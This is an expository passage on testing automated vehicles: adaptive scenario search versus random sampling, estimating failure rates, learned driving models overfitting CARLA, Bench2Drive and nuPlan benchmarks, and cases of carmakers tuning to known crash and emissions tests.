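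This comparison provides limited evidence about sampling traffic because it varied only the vehicle's own speed (9 to 11 m/s) and the distance at which its brakes activate (25 to 45 metres). The activation distance is a setting of the braking function, so the study effectively tested many versions of that function. GLIS concentrated on high speeds and short activation distances, where engineers would already have expected poor performance. The result therefore shows that GLIS can find a weak region efficiently, but doesn't establish whether it can find one that engineers would not expect.

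More than 25 other variables, such as the weather and the exact starting position, also varied in the simulator but were not part of the search. The same speed and activation distance could therefore give different safety margins, mostly because of unlisted conditions such as the shape of the road. If the decision to move on is based on one lucky pass, the search may leave parameter values where the vehicle performs poorly too early.

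Molin and colleagues recommend combining space-filling points, which cover the parameter space and may reveal patterns, with a search, which finds critical scenarios faster. They also note that independent points can be simulated in parallel, while each new point in a search depends on earlier results. When simulations take little compute and many computers are available, space-filling sampling may therefore find as many failures as a search in the same time.

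Schütt and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, another method that fits a predictive surface and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In one scenario, a vehicle turned at a T-junction while another car tried to reach the junction at the same time. In about 300 runs, the search found a region with collisions. A grid of 15 values for each of the three parameters would have needed 3,375 runs. They calculated this number for comparison but did not run the grid, so the comparison doesn't show which method would have found more failures.

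Schütt and colleagues then grouped similar scenarios and picked representatives. For another intersection, this reduced about 400 simulated scenarios to 32. If developers use the same 32 after every change, they again have a fixed test set, which contains cases that were hard for an older version of the system. Schütt and colleagues say future work must still establish how well such a selection covers the logical scenario and how likely it is to miss unknown critical cases.

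Following the safety margin can also lead a search away from a flaw. In the earlier example, the vehicle brakes normally except for a flaw between 43 and 47 km/h. Outside this range, the remaining gap shrinks smoothly towards the EU boundary, with no sign of the flaw. The search may use its runs along the boundary near 60 km/h, where the vehicle comes close to a collision but always avoids it. Algorithms such as GLIS reduce this risk by also testing unexplored parameter values, but this leaves fewer runs for finding small margins.

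### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

In the braking study, 3 per cent of the Halton runs and 16 per cent of the search runs ended in a violation, although both methods used the same simulator and parameter ranges. The Halton figure is a rough estimate of the share of the parameter space in which violations occur. The search figure depends on how soon GLIS found the weak region and how long it kept sampling there. Neither figure measures how often the braking function would fail in traffic, because neither method used an exposure distribution.

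A large number of collisions may also come from only one weakness. For example, if a search finds 40 collisions between 34 and 36 km/h, the same late brake command may have caused all of them. Another vehicle with four unrelated flaws could have fewer collisions but need more repairs.

A search that finds no failures is just as difficult to interpret. The upper bound of about 3/n applies to independent random draws, but the points in a search depend on each other. Seventy search runs without a failure might all lie in one corner of the parameter space. A tester who needs a bound must choose some runs at random, independently of the search results.

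Studies also differ in which events they count. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers published between 2017 and 2020. It defines a critical scenario as one with a potential risk of harm that needs explicit consideration, which is much broader than a crash. It also distinguishes conditions that cause the system to make an error, such as glare, from traffic situations in which an error can easily lead to harm. For example, a camera may briefly miss a car without consequences if the tracking software fills the gap or the car is far away. A search that varies only speeds and distances can create dangerous traffic situations but may never test the system in glare.

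When a tested vehicle fails, other traffic may be the cause. The critical region that Schütt and colleagues found at the T-junction contained collisions caused by the tested vehicle and others caused by the car that crossed its path. To separate the two, Molin and colleagues propose counting a violation against the tested vehicle if the surrounding traffic had behaved as assumed during a set period beforehand. In one of their runs, the tested vehicle got too close before the car ahead braked harder than the assumed limit. This counts as a failure under their rule, but would not under a conventional one, because the other car broke the assumption at some point in the run.

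Testers can still use a search to prepare an estimate. They first look for regions where the vehicle performs poorly, then build a sampling distribution q under which these regions are sampled often and every other part of the space has a reasonable chance of being sampled. They draw new cases from q and weight the results. They leave the failures found in the search out of the estimate because those failures helped to choose q.

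### When the vehicle changes

A search adapts to the version it tests. Suppose it finds that a vehicle brakes too late for cut-ins around 35 km/h, and the engineers make the brakes react sooner. The new version may brake hard for cars that only drift towards the lane marking. The old search produced no such cases, because the old version handled them well. Rerunning the test cases from that search would therefore show that the repair worked without revealing the new problem.

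Schütt and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work that used a search to generate scenarios for training a driving function. They conclude that the method does not yield a suitable set of test scenarios, because each scenario depended on the state of the function at that moment and the function kept changing. In their own T-junction experiments, they ran separate trials for cautious, normal and aggressive driving.

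Importance sampling works better for a new version, provided that the tester draws new cases. The weights depend only on p and q, so the estimate remains correct on average even if q was designed for the old version. But it may become very imprecise if the new version fails at parameter values rarely drawn from q. Before reusing q, the tester can run a few hundred exposure draws to look for failures at unexpected values.

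### The loop of testing and training

Developers can use the failures they find in a learned system to train it further. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) combines a learned driver with algorithms that test it without access to its inner workings. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method intended to make driving more robust in rare situations.

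*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuous loop. Each round generates 200 scenarios, tests the vehicle in them and stores the results to guide the next round. Developers can also use the failures to upgrade the vehicle. The difficult scenarios change as the vehicle's abilities change, and the loop continues with the new version.

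The method chooses the 200 scenarios by treating every point in the parameter space as the centre of a sphere. Old spheres repel new ones into unexplored areas. Points at which the vehicle failed have smaller spheres and repel less, so the method runs more tests near them. Testing ends when the spheres fill nearly the whole space.

Ge and colleagues tried the testing half of this loop in a simulation of a car cutting in on a two-lane road. The tested vehicle was a simple model that slowed down when the gap ahead became too small, and it did not learn between rounds. A scenario counted as critical if the TTC fell below a threshold or the vehicle braked too hard. The method found more critical scenarios than either ordinary random sampling or randomised space-filling points. The space-filling points covered the parameter space very well but found critical scenarios slowly.

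The vehicle's score in this study was 4,000, the maximum, minus the number of critical scenarios found. All methods tested the same vehicle model, so the difference in score comes from the search, although Ge and colleagues regard the lower score under their method as a more accurate evaluation. The score can be used to compare two vehicles only if both undergo the same search with the same number of runs, and even then it is not a failure rate.

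The stopping rule also depends on the assumption that all points within a sphere give the same result. In one of their experiments, the spheres had a radius of 0.06 for passes and 0.04 for failures. In a three-dimensional space with sides of length 1, about a thousand of the larger spheres have the same total volume as the space. With seven parameters, the number Ge and colleagues use to describe one driver, matching the volume would take about 76 million spheres. Larger spheres reduce the number of tests but make it more likely that a flaw lies inside a sphere already counted as safe.

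Once developers train a vehicle on its failures, they can no longer use those stored scenarios as the final test. Ge and colleagues note that automated vehicles rarely make mistakes in scenarios on which they have trained. Suppose a vehicle fails in 5 per cent of all cut-ins, and its developers collect 200 of these failures. After retraining, the vehicle passes 190 of the 200, or 95 per cent, but its failure rate in new random cut-ins falls only from 5 to 3 per cent.

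A fair final test therefore needs a new sample from the whole parameter space, drawn after the developers have frozen the system. The search must not influence the sample, and the developers must not use the cases or the results for training or for choosing between versions until the test is over.

The tester may still use importance sampling with a distribution based on earlier failures, because the weights correct for that choice as long as every case has a chance of being selected. With ordinary random draws, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent still takes 299 runs without a failure, however many scenarios the training loop has already used. Some of the final cases should also run in a different simulator or on a track, in case the system has overfitted to the training simulator.

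## Learned driving systems on known and unseen scenarios

The last example described a hypothetical vehicle that improved more on its stored failures than on new cut-ins. Researchers check whether real systems show this gap by testing the same learned driving model on scenarios like those in its training data and then on changed versions of those scenarios.

Most of these experiments use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) note that benchmarks such as nuPlan and NAVSIM have very realistic sensor data, but that CARLA gives researchers more freedom to change the scenarios.

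### Training towns and withheld towns

CARLA's maps are numbered towns, so researchers can train a model in some towns and test it in others. A test consists of set routes with difficult traffic situations along the way. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define the usual measure, the driving score, as

driving score = R · P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number, for instance 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

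CARLA also runs a public leaderboard. The types of traffic situation are public, but entrants must first qualify on a map they have not seen, and the organisers run the submitted software on cloud servers. According to CARLA, each team currently gets 20 submissions a month. Entrants cannot train on the unseen map's streets, but they can still use their 20 monthly scores to pick whichever version happens to do best.

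*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports scores for end-to-end models in both known and unseen towns. These models turn data from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) directly into a driving plan. For reference, the paper includes an "expert", a rule-based program that reads exact positions from the simulator.

| System | Driving score, training towns | Driving score, withheld towns | Share of expert's score, training towns | Share of expert's score, withheld towns |
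|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 69 | 70 | 85% | 74% |
| TCP | 48 | 58 | 59% | 62% |
| TransFuser | 47 | 39 | 58% | 41% |
| Expert | 81 | 94 | – | – |

TransFuser++ scores about the same on both benchmarks, but the expert's scores suggest that the routes in the withheld towns are easier. Relative to the expert, TransFuser++ and TransFuser do worse in the withheld towns, while TCP does slightly better. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in traffic density and in whether they penalise ignored stop signs, and because Jaeger and colleagues retrained the systems for the withheld towns.

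A cleaner experiment keeps the routes the same and changes only the training data. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact positions of other road users and so has no perception errors. On CARLA's 20 validation routes, its driving score, adjusted for long routes, was 28.6 with recordings from the test town in its training data and 13.4 without them. They list a similar relative drop, from 4.9 to 2.1, for a version of TransFuser++ from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024).

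The routes were identical, so harder cases cannot explain this drop. Almost 40 per cent of PlanT 2.0's training data came from the test town. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed those recordings, they repeated others to keep the dataset the same size, which also made the data less varied. To separate the effect of losing variety from that of losing the test town, they would have to replace the removed recordings with equally varied ones from another town. Training in the test town is legitimate if the vehicle will only ever drive there, but it becomes a problem when the developer uses the score as evidence for other towns.

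### Shortcuts behind good scores

Testing a model in a town withheld from training does not expose every kind of overfitting. Many CARLA models receive their route as target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". In withheld towns, the version with target points completed 84 per cent of the route on average and never strayed far from it, while the version with commands completed 56 per cent.

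When researchers forced cars out of their lane, the models steered towards the nearest target point, which brought them back to the centre of the lane. This is a shortcut, a rule that works in training without the understanding the task seems to need. When the next target point lay beyond a bend, some models cut the corner and drove into the opposite lane. Because the towns withheld from training also have target points, the shortcut raises the score there too. Changing the model's architecture and adding training images from shifted and rotated camera positions together reduced collisions with roadside objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

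Gerstenecker and colleagues found another shortcut in a CARLA cut-in scenario, where a parked car pulls out in front of the tested vehicle. The PlanT 2.0 model learned to slow down before the parked car moved, apparently because no other scenario has the same arrangement of parked cars. The tested vehicle's speed determines when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delays the cut-in, and the training data contained no late cut-ins. When the researchers placed the vehicle less than 6 metres from the parked car, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

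The model had in effect learned to recognise the test, although nobody intended it to. Random timing would make this shortcut less useful, and Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied timing in the training data. Varying only the speed of the parked car would leave in place the arrangement that the model recognises.

### Good scores from the wrong measure

A system can also come to fit the scoring rule. Suppose a vehicle hits another car once in every quarter of a CARLA route and commits no other infractions. Its driving score is 25 × 0.60, or 15, after a quarter of the route and 50 × 0.36, or 18, after half, but it falls to 13 by the end. The vehicle therefore scores highest if it stops halfway and waits for the simulation to end the route, which happens after 180 seconds without any action.

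CARLA reports that participants discovered they could raise their scores by stopping partway through a route, and looked for the best moment to stop. In March 2025 it replaced the multiplied penalties with a linear formula but left the routes and scenarios unchanged. New routes would not have solved the problem, because stopping partway would have raised scores on those too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports a related flaw in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, where a bias towards standing still dominates the comfort measure.

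nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording and compares the planner's intended path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car and has to live with its own errors. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested several planners both ways on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The closed-loop scores in the table are for traffic that reacts to the tested car.

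| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, ignores other road users | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule-based with learned addition | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score even though it receives no information about other cars. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, scores higher than every purely learned planner in closed-loop tests.

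PDM-Hybrid scores well in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but it drives exactly like PDM-Closed. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, while the open-loop score covers eight. The learned part of PDM-Hybrid changes only the later seconds, which doubles the open-loop score without affecting the driving. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores. Dauner and colleagues explain this effect and advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning. They also say they did not specifically test new towns or new types of scenario.

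### The same routes with one change

The Bench2Drive test has 220 short routes covering 44 types of scenario. According to *Bench2Drive* (2024), its official training data consist of 13,638 clips spread evenly over the same 44 types. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle familiar situations at particular locations and in particular weather, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle other situations.

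*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this limit with 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other keeps the same location, traffic and destination but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or turning a parked car sideways. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes, which entrants may not use for training. The table gives averages over three runs, alongside the driving scores reported earlier for Bench2Drive.

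| System | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Driving score, Fail2Drive standard routes | Success rate, standard routes | Success rate, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 82.6 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 83.3 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 74.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 53.0 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 59.9 | 24.7 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
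| UniAD | 45.8 | 47.5 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

All seven learned models succeed less often on the changed routes, with an average relative drop of 22.8 per cent. The expert's success rate barely falls, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert by hand to handle the new scenarios. Its result therefore shows that a vehicle can solve them but doesn't show that they are as easy as the standard ones.

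Some changes make the task harder. When a wall across the road was printed with a full-size picture of a road, the four best models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. In a camera image, the picture could easily pass for a real road. But TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though it also has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it.

The changes to construction sites are stronger evidence of overfitting. Scores for these tests are the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. When the traffic cones were removed but the large warning sign was left, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, although it receives exact object positions, including the sign's. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. The models had learned to change lanes when they detected particular objects, instead of checking whether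 the lane was free. This shortcut works on Bench2Drive because the training data and the test both use CARLA's standard construction site. It fails when the site changes slightly, so it counts as tuning to the tests.

The models handled some other changes better. On routes where something unfamiliar should make the vehicle slow down, the four best models' scores fell by an average of 7 per cent. Most also ignored irrelevant objects beside the road, but their scores fell by 54 per cent where the correct response itself was unusual, such as waiting behind a completely blocked road. A control experiment could retrain the same models on varied construction sites and blockages, with the total amount of data unchanged, and test them on further variants. If they succeeded, a lack of variety in training would be the more likely explanation for the failures.

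### Sweeping one parameter

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) comes closer to the parameter sampling described earlier. The researchers vary one measured quantity, hold the rest of the scene constant, and find the value at which a driving system's behaviour changes. In one series, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The tested car is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count widths below 2.30 metres as blocked. They ran each width three times. The boundaries in the table are the widths at which a system attempts the passage, or gets through without contact, in half the runs.

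| System | Boundary for attempting (m) | Boundary for passing cleanly (m) | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 | 3.14 | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 | 2.79 | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 | 2.51 | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Attempts every width | 2.90 | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | Attempts every width | 3.38 | 0 | 52.2 |

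The widest corridor is wider than every boundary, so a fixed test at that width would show little about these differences. The driving score doesn't reliably show them either. SimLingo scores highest on the blocked widths because it pushes past the parked cars and completes more of the route.

A boundary found in one scenario does not necessarily apply in another. Of the systems tested, SimLingo needs the widest corridor between parked cars, but in a second series with street barriers and a vending machine, it passes cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 metres, the lowest limit of any system.

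In another series, a vending machine and two bins stand progressively further into an open road. TFv6 stayed behind them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stood in its lane. It passed cleanly every time only at the deepest intrusion, which ought to be the hardest setting. Performance was not monotonic in intrusion depth, so a tester could not infer from its success at the deepest setting that the shallower ones were safe.

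This study also provides some evidence against overfitting to particular objects. Bulat and colleagues placed fourteen different objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres free. All six systems drove past twelve of the objects without contact in every run. The result shows that a new object alone need not confuse these models. However, the task was easy with that much space, so it remains unclear how they would handle a new object with less room.

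The experiments show where behaviour changes but not why, because they do not compare versions of a model trained with and without similar scenarios. Three runs at each setting are also very few, since the upper bound on the failure rate is still 63 per cent when all three pass. CARLA adds its own randomness. Five runs of one case with the same traffic seed produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

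### Harder cases as a rival explanation

A driving system may score lower on changed scenarios because it had fitted the original benchmark scenarios, because the changed ones are harder, or for both reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers can train two versions of a model, one with the benchmark scenarios in its training data and one without, keeping the amount and variety of data equal. They then test both versions on the original and changed scenarios.

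Suppose the version trained on the benchmark's scenarios falls from 90 to 60 per cent on new cases, and the other version falls from 70 to 58. The second version's 12-point fall is an estimate of how much harder the new cases are. The first version fell 18 points further, which suggests that it had an advantage confined to the benchmark. If both had fallen by 30 points, the greater difficulty of the new cases would be enough to explain the drop.

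None of the experiments above includes all four measurements. One way to compensate is to confirm that the changed scenarios are solvable. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that edits recorded traffic so that another vehicle endangers the tested one. On each test platform, two learned planners drove 100 edited scenarios and the 100 originals. They failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the edited scenarios, although reference driving responses could avoid a collision in every one.

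But some avoidable collisions are harder to avoid than others. The same study made the other vehicle's behaviour more severe in 64 braking scenarios, and one planner's failure rate rose from 13 to 42 per cent. Both the milder and the more severe sets were edited, and the planner stayed the same, so the extra severity alone accounts for the 29-point rise. An increase of 5 to 15 points is therefore weak evidence of tuning.

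Rule-based planners provide another comparison because they do not learn from the benchmark's training data. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs roadworks from dashcam videos and tests planners trained on ordinary nuPlan driving. A rule-based planner scored 20 to 35 points higher than the purely learned ones. All the planners faced the same roadworks, so the difficulty of the roadworks alone cannot explain the gap. However, Dauner and colleagues had already found a 20-point gap between the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned PlanCNN in ordinary nuPlan scenarios. To show that roadworks hurt learned planners more, researchers would have to compare the same planners in both ordinary scenarios and roadworks, and measure how the gap changes.

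Rule-based planners can fit a benchmark too. PDM-Closed scores 92 on nuPlan even though it cannot change lanes, and it picks its manoeuvres with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles, road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a rule-based planner that can change lanes and nearly doubles the best earlier rule-based score on interPlan. The older planners' low scores on interPlan reflect missing abilities, such as lane changing, that ordinary nuPlan scenarios had given their designers little reason to include.

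Retraining a model can show whether it is capable of a new task. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares a driving model before and after extra training with perturbations such as mud, glare and raindrops. Both versions completed all three runs in normal conditions. In four altered conditions, again with three runs each, the original version failed 11 of 12 runs and the retrained version failed none. The conditions were therefore not too hard for this kind of model. But the retrained version may not do as well in conditions its training didn't cover.

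Sensor noise is a less clear case because it removes information that any driver would need. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests models that adjust to noisy images while driving. On ten Bench2Drive routes, adaptation reduced the share of routes with collisions from 70 to 40 per cent for TransFuser++. The images were no clearer, so lost information cannot explain all the earlier collisions. However, the improvement amounts to three routes, and where several settings were available, the study reports the one that scored best after adaptation. Selecting settings on the test cases in this way may exaggerate the benefit.

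### New test sets for image classifiers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from outside driving. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same public test sets, which gave them many chances to fit their systems to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets and ran existing classifiers on them. Scores fell, but the ranking largely held. If reusing the old test sets had mainly favored classifiers that happened to suit those images, many of the top classifiers should have dropped in the ranking.

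Fail2Drive's results are mixed by this standard. Orion, TCP and UniAD remain the bottom three on the changed routes, in the same order. Among the top four, three of the six pairwise comparisons reverse, and PlanT 2.0 loses first place to TransFuser++. These four models are about six points apart on the changed routes, so with 100 routes some of the reordering may be due to chance.

A more basic difference from the image experiment is that Fail2Drive deliberately changes the kind of situation, whereas Recht and colleagues wanted new images of the same kind as the old ones. Fail2Drive's standard routes are closer to that experiment, since they present familiar CARLA scenarios at mostly new locations. PlanT 2.0, SimLingo and TransFuser++ score at most five points lower on these routes than on Bench2Drive, and UniAD scores slightly higher. HiP-AD loses 13 points, Orion 25 and TCP 35. The first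 four systems are therefore unlikely to be heavily fitted to the 220 Bench2Drive routes. Such fitting could explain the larger drops of the other three, but so could the different mix of scenarios.

nuPlan offers a similar check. An early version of PDM-Hybrid had closed-loop scores of 92 and 93 on the researchers' own public selection of scenarios, and 93 on both measures in the official challenge. Its driving thus showed no sign of fitting the public cases, although a planner based mostly on rules has fewer ways to do so than a large learned model.

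Reusing a small driving test may also be riskier than the result for image classifiers suggests. If a developer again keeps the best-scoring of 20 equally good versions, this time with a true success rate of 70 per cent each, the winner's score on 220 independent routes will be about six points too high on average. On 50,000 images, it would be only about 0.4 points too high. PlanT 2.0 lost far more than six points on the changed routes (27), so selection by score is unlikely to be the main cause of that drop. The construction-site results suggest that the cause was training on too few variants of each situation.

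A stable ranking is also less reassuring for vehicles than for image classifiers, because an approval authority needs to know whether a vehicle is safe enough, while researchers choosing a classifier mainly need to know which one is better. If every vehicle failed twice as often on new cut-ins as on known ones, the ranking would not change.

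## Production cars measured in and beside the known test

Researchers have also looked for this kind of overfitting in cars already on sale, by measuring them both in a published test and under slightly different conditions. The clearest cases concern crash protection and exhaust emissions, where manufacturers knew the test in advance and had years to prepare for it.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

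The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, rates how well cars protect the people inside. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. The test represents a car hitting a tree or pole with its front corner, an impact that bypasses most of the structure built to absorb a crash. The car always hit the barrier on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger.

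Most models did badly at first, and manufacturers began to redesign them. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, found three strategies: a stronger passenger compartment, fender structures that absorb energy, and added parts that push the car sideways during the impact. IIHS noticed that some cars had the extra structure only on the driver's side, so it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. The table shows the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin.

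| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating (provisional) | Visible structure on the two sides | Passenger-side intrusion, compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Symmetrical | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Virtually the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Substantially more |
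| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Asymmetrical | About 25 cm more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Symmetrical | Substantially more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Asymmetrical | About 33 cm more |

Six of the seven cars did worse on the passenger side, though tuning may not explain all six results. IIHS chose these cars because they had done well on the driver's side, and some may have been lucky there. Cars are also naturally asymmetrical, since the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. According to IIHS, normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but its rating fell because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

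IIHS infers from the crash results that the manufacturers of the CX-5 and the Forester probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only, a difference that an inspection would not reveal.

The RAV4 is the clearest case. The 2013 model had a poor driver-side rating, which rose to good after Toyota strengthened the car from late 2014. IIHS's *Small overlap front* confirms that Toyota reinforced the driver's side and made no such changes to the passenger side, which was not yet tested. In the redesigned car, the lower door-hinge pillar moved inwards by 9 cm in the driver-side test and by 40 cm in the passenger-side test, in which the passenger door also opened.

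IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test, which involves 40 per cent of the car's width, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide and face this test on the right-hand side in countries where the driver sits there. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to make both sides equally strong for it. Of the two types of crash, the RAV4 protected the passenger side well only in the one already tested on both sides. Natural asymmetry alone cannot easily explain this difference, although the comparison covers only two vehicles.

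The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In the RAV4 tests, the head injury value was lower for the passenger dummy (102) than for the driver dummy (163), and the two chests were compressed almost equally, so head and chest measurements alone would not have revealed a problem. The difference appeared in the cabin structure and the lower legs, with a peak foot acceleration of 118 g on the passenger side against 62 g on the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, likewise attribute the different ratings across the seven cars mainly to greater intrusion.

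IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so none of this required deception. Toyota told The New York Times (*Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, 2016) that it had acted on the driver's side immediately instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. It had begun including improvements on both sides with the 2016 Prius. The driver-side fix made drivers safer, but it also made the good rating misleading for front-seat passengers.

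### When the passenger side began to count

IIHS already had a test that gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen both sides. According to Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, it chooses at random whether to test the driver's or the passenger's side of a car's roof. If a manufacturer reinforces only one side, each model has an even chance of being tested on its weak side. Across five such models, the chance that the weak side is never tested is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. This is random sampling from a parameter space with just two values, and its purpose is to get manufacturers to prepare for both, which they can easily do.

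IIHS considered choosing the side at random for the small overlap crash test but decided to rate both sides. Two tests cost more than one, but a single random test would leave one side of each model unmeasured. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (October 2017) gave the first official results. Of the other three cars, one was rated acceptable and two marginal. No car had a poor or marginal structural rating, and the most common weakness was now the airbags, which protected the head inconsistently in five cars.

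IIHS also made a good or acceptable result in the new passenger-side rating a condition of its highest award for 2018 models. For 2019, the highest award required a good result and the second-highest at least an acceptable one, according to IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018).

The rise from one good result among seven vehicles to ten among 13 overstates what the rating achieved, because the first group were small SUVs and the second were midsize cars. For a closer comparison, Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) lists a later group of small SUVs, with five good ratings out of seven, one marginal and one poor. These were different models, though, and some might have done well in 2016 too.

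Toyota redesigned the RAV4 for 2019, and IIHS's *2019 Toyota RAV4* gives it a good rating on both sides. The lower hinge pillar moved inwards by 2 cm in the driver-side test and by 5 and 6 cm in two passenger-side tests. In the previous model, it moved 9 cm on the driver side and 40 cm on the passenger side. Toyota had already been moving its cars to new platforms with protection on both sides, so the rating may have strengthened an existing plan.

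Some asymmetry also remained in cars that did well. In the first official group, the Mazda 6's hinge pillar moved inwards by about 23 cm on the passenger side and 13 cm on the driver's side. The car still earned a good rating overall because its belts and airbags protected the dummies.

IIHS runs only some of these crashes itself. If a model has a good driver-side rating, the manufacturer can submit video and data from its own passenger-side test, which IIHS rates and occasionally audits. This lets more models compete for an award. The audits matter because a manufacturer that crashed several cars and submitted only the best result would gain the same advantage as one that retook a random test until it passed.

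Extending the test to the passenger's side still left the rear seats untested. When IIHS updated its moderate overlap test to assess rear-passenger protection, its *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* reported that two of 15 small SUVs were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. Front-seat protection in this crash had been good for many years, so the result fits the idea that manufacturers improve what a test measures. It is weaker evidence than the RAV4's hinge pillars, because a rear passenger sits in a different place with different belts and airbags, and there is no record of an engineer deciding to leave the rear seat unchanged.

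### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

Emissions test results can be compared with years of ordinary driving. In Europe, a car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions come from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked how far emissions on the road exceed these official figures. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. At those rates, a car with an official value of 120 grams per kilometre would have emitted about 125 grams per kilometre on the road if registered in 2001 and 164 if registered in 2016.

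Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* cites earlier ICCT figures that put the gap at 9 per cent for 2001 and 42 per cent for 2016. These levels differ from those above, but the gap grew by 33 percentage points in both sets of figures.

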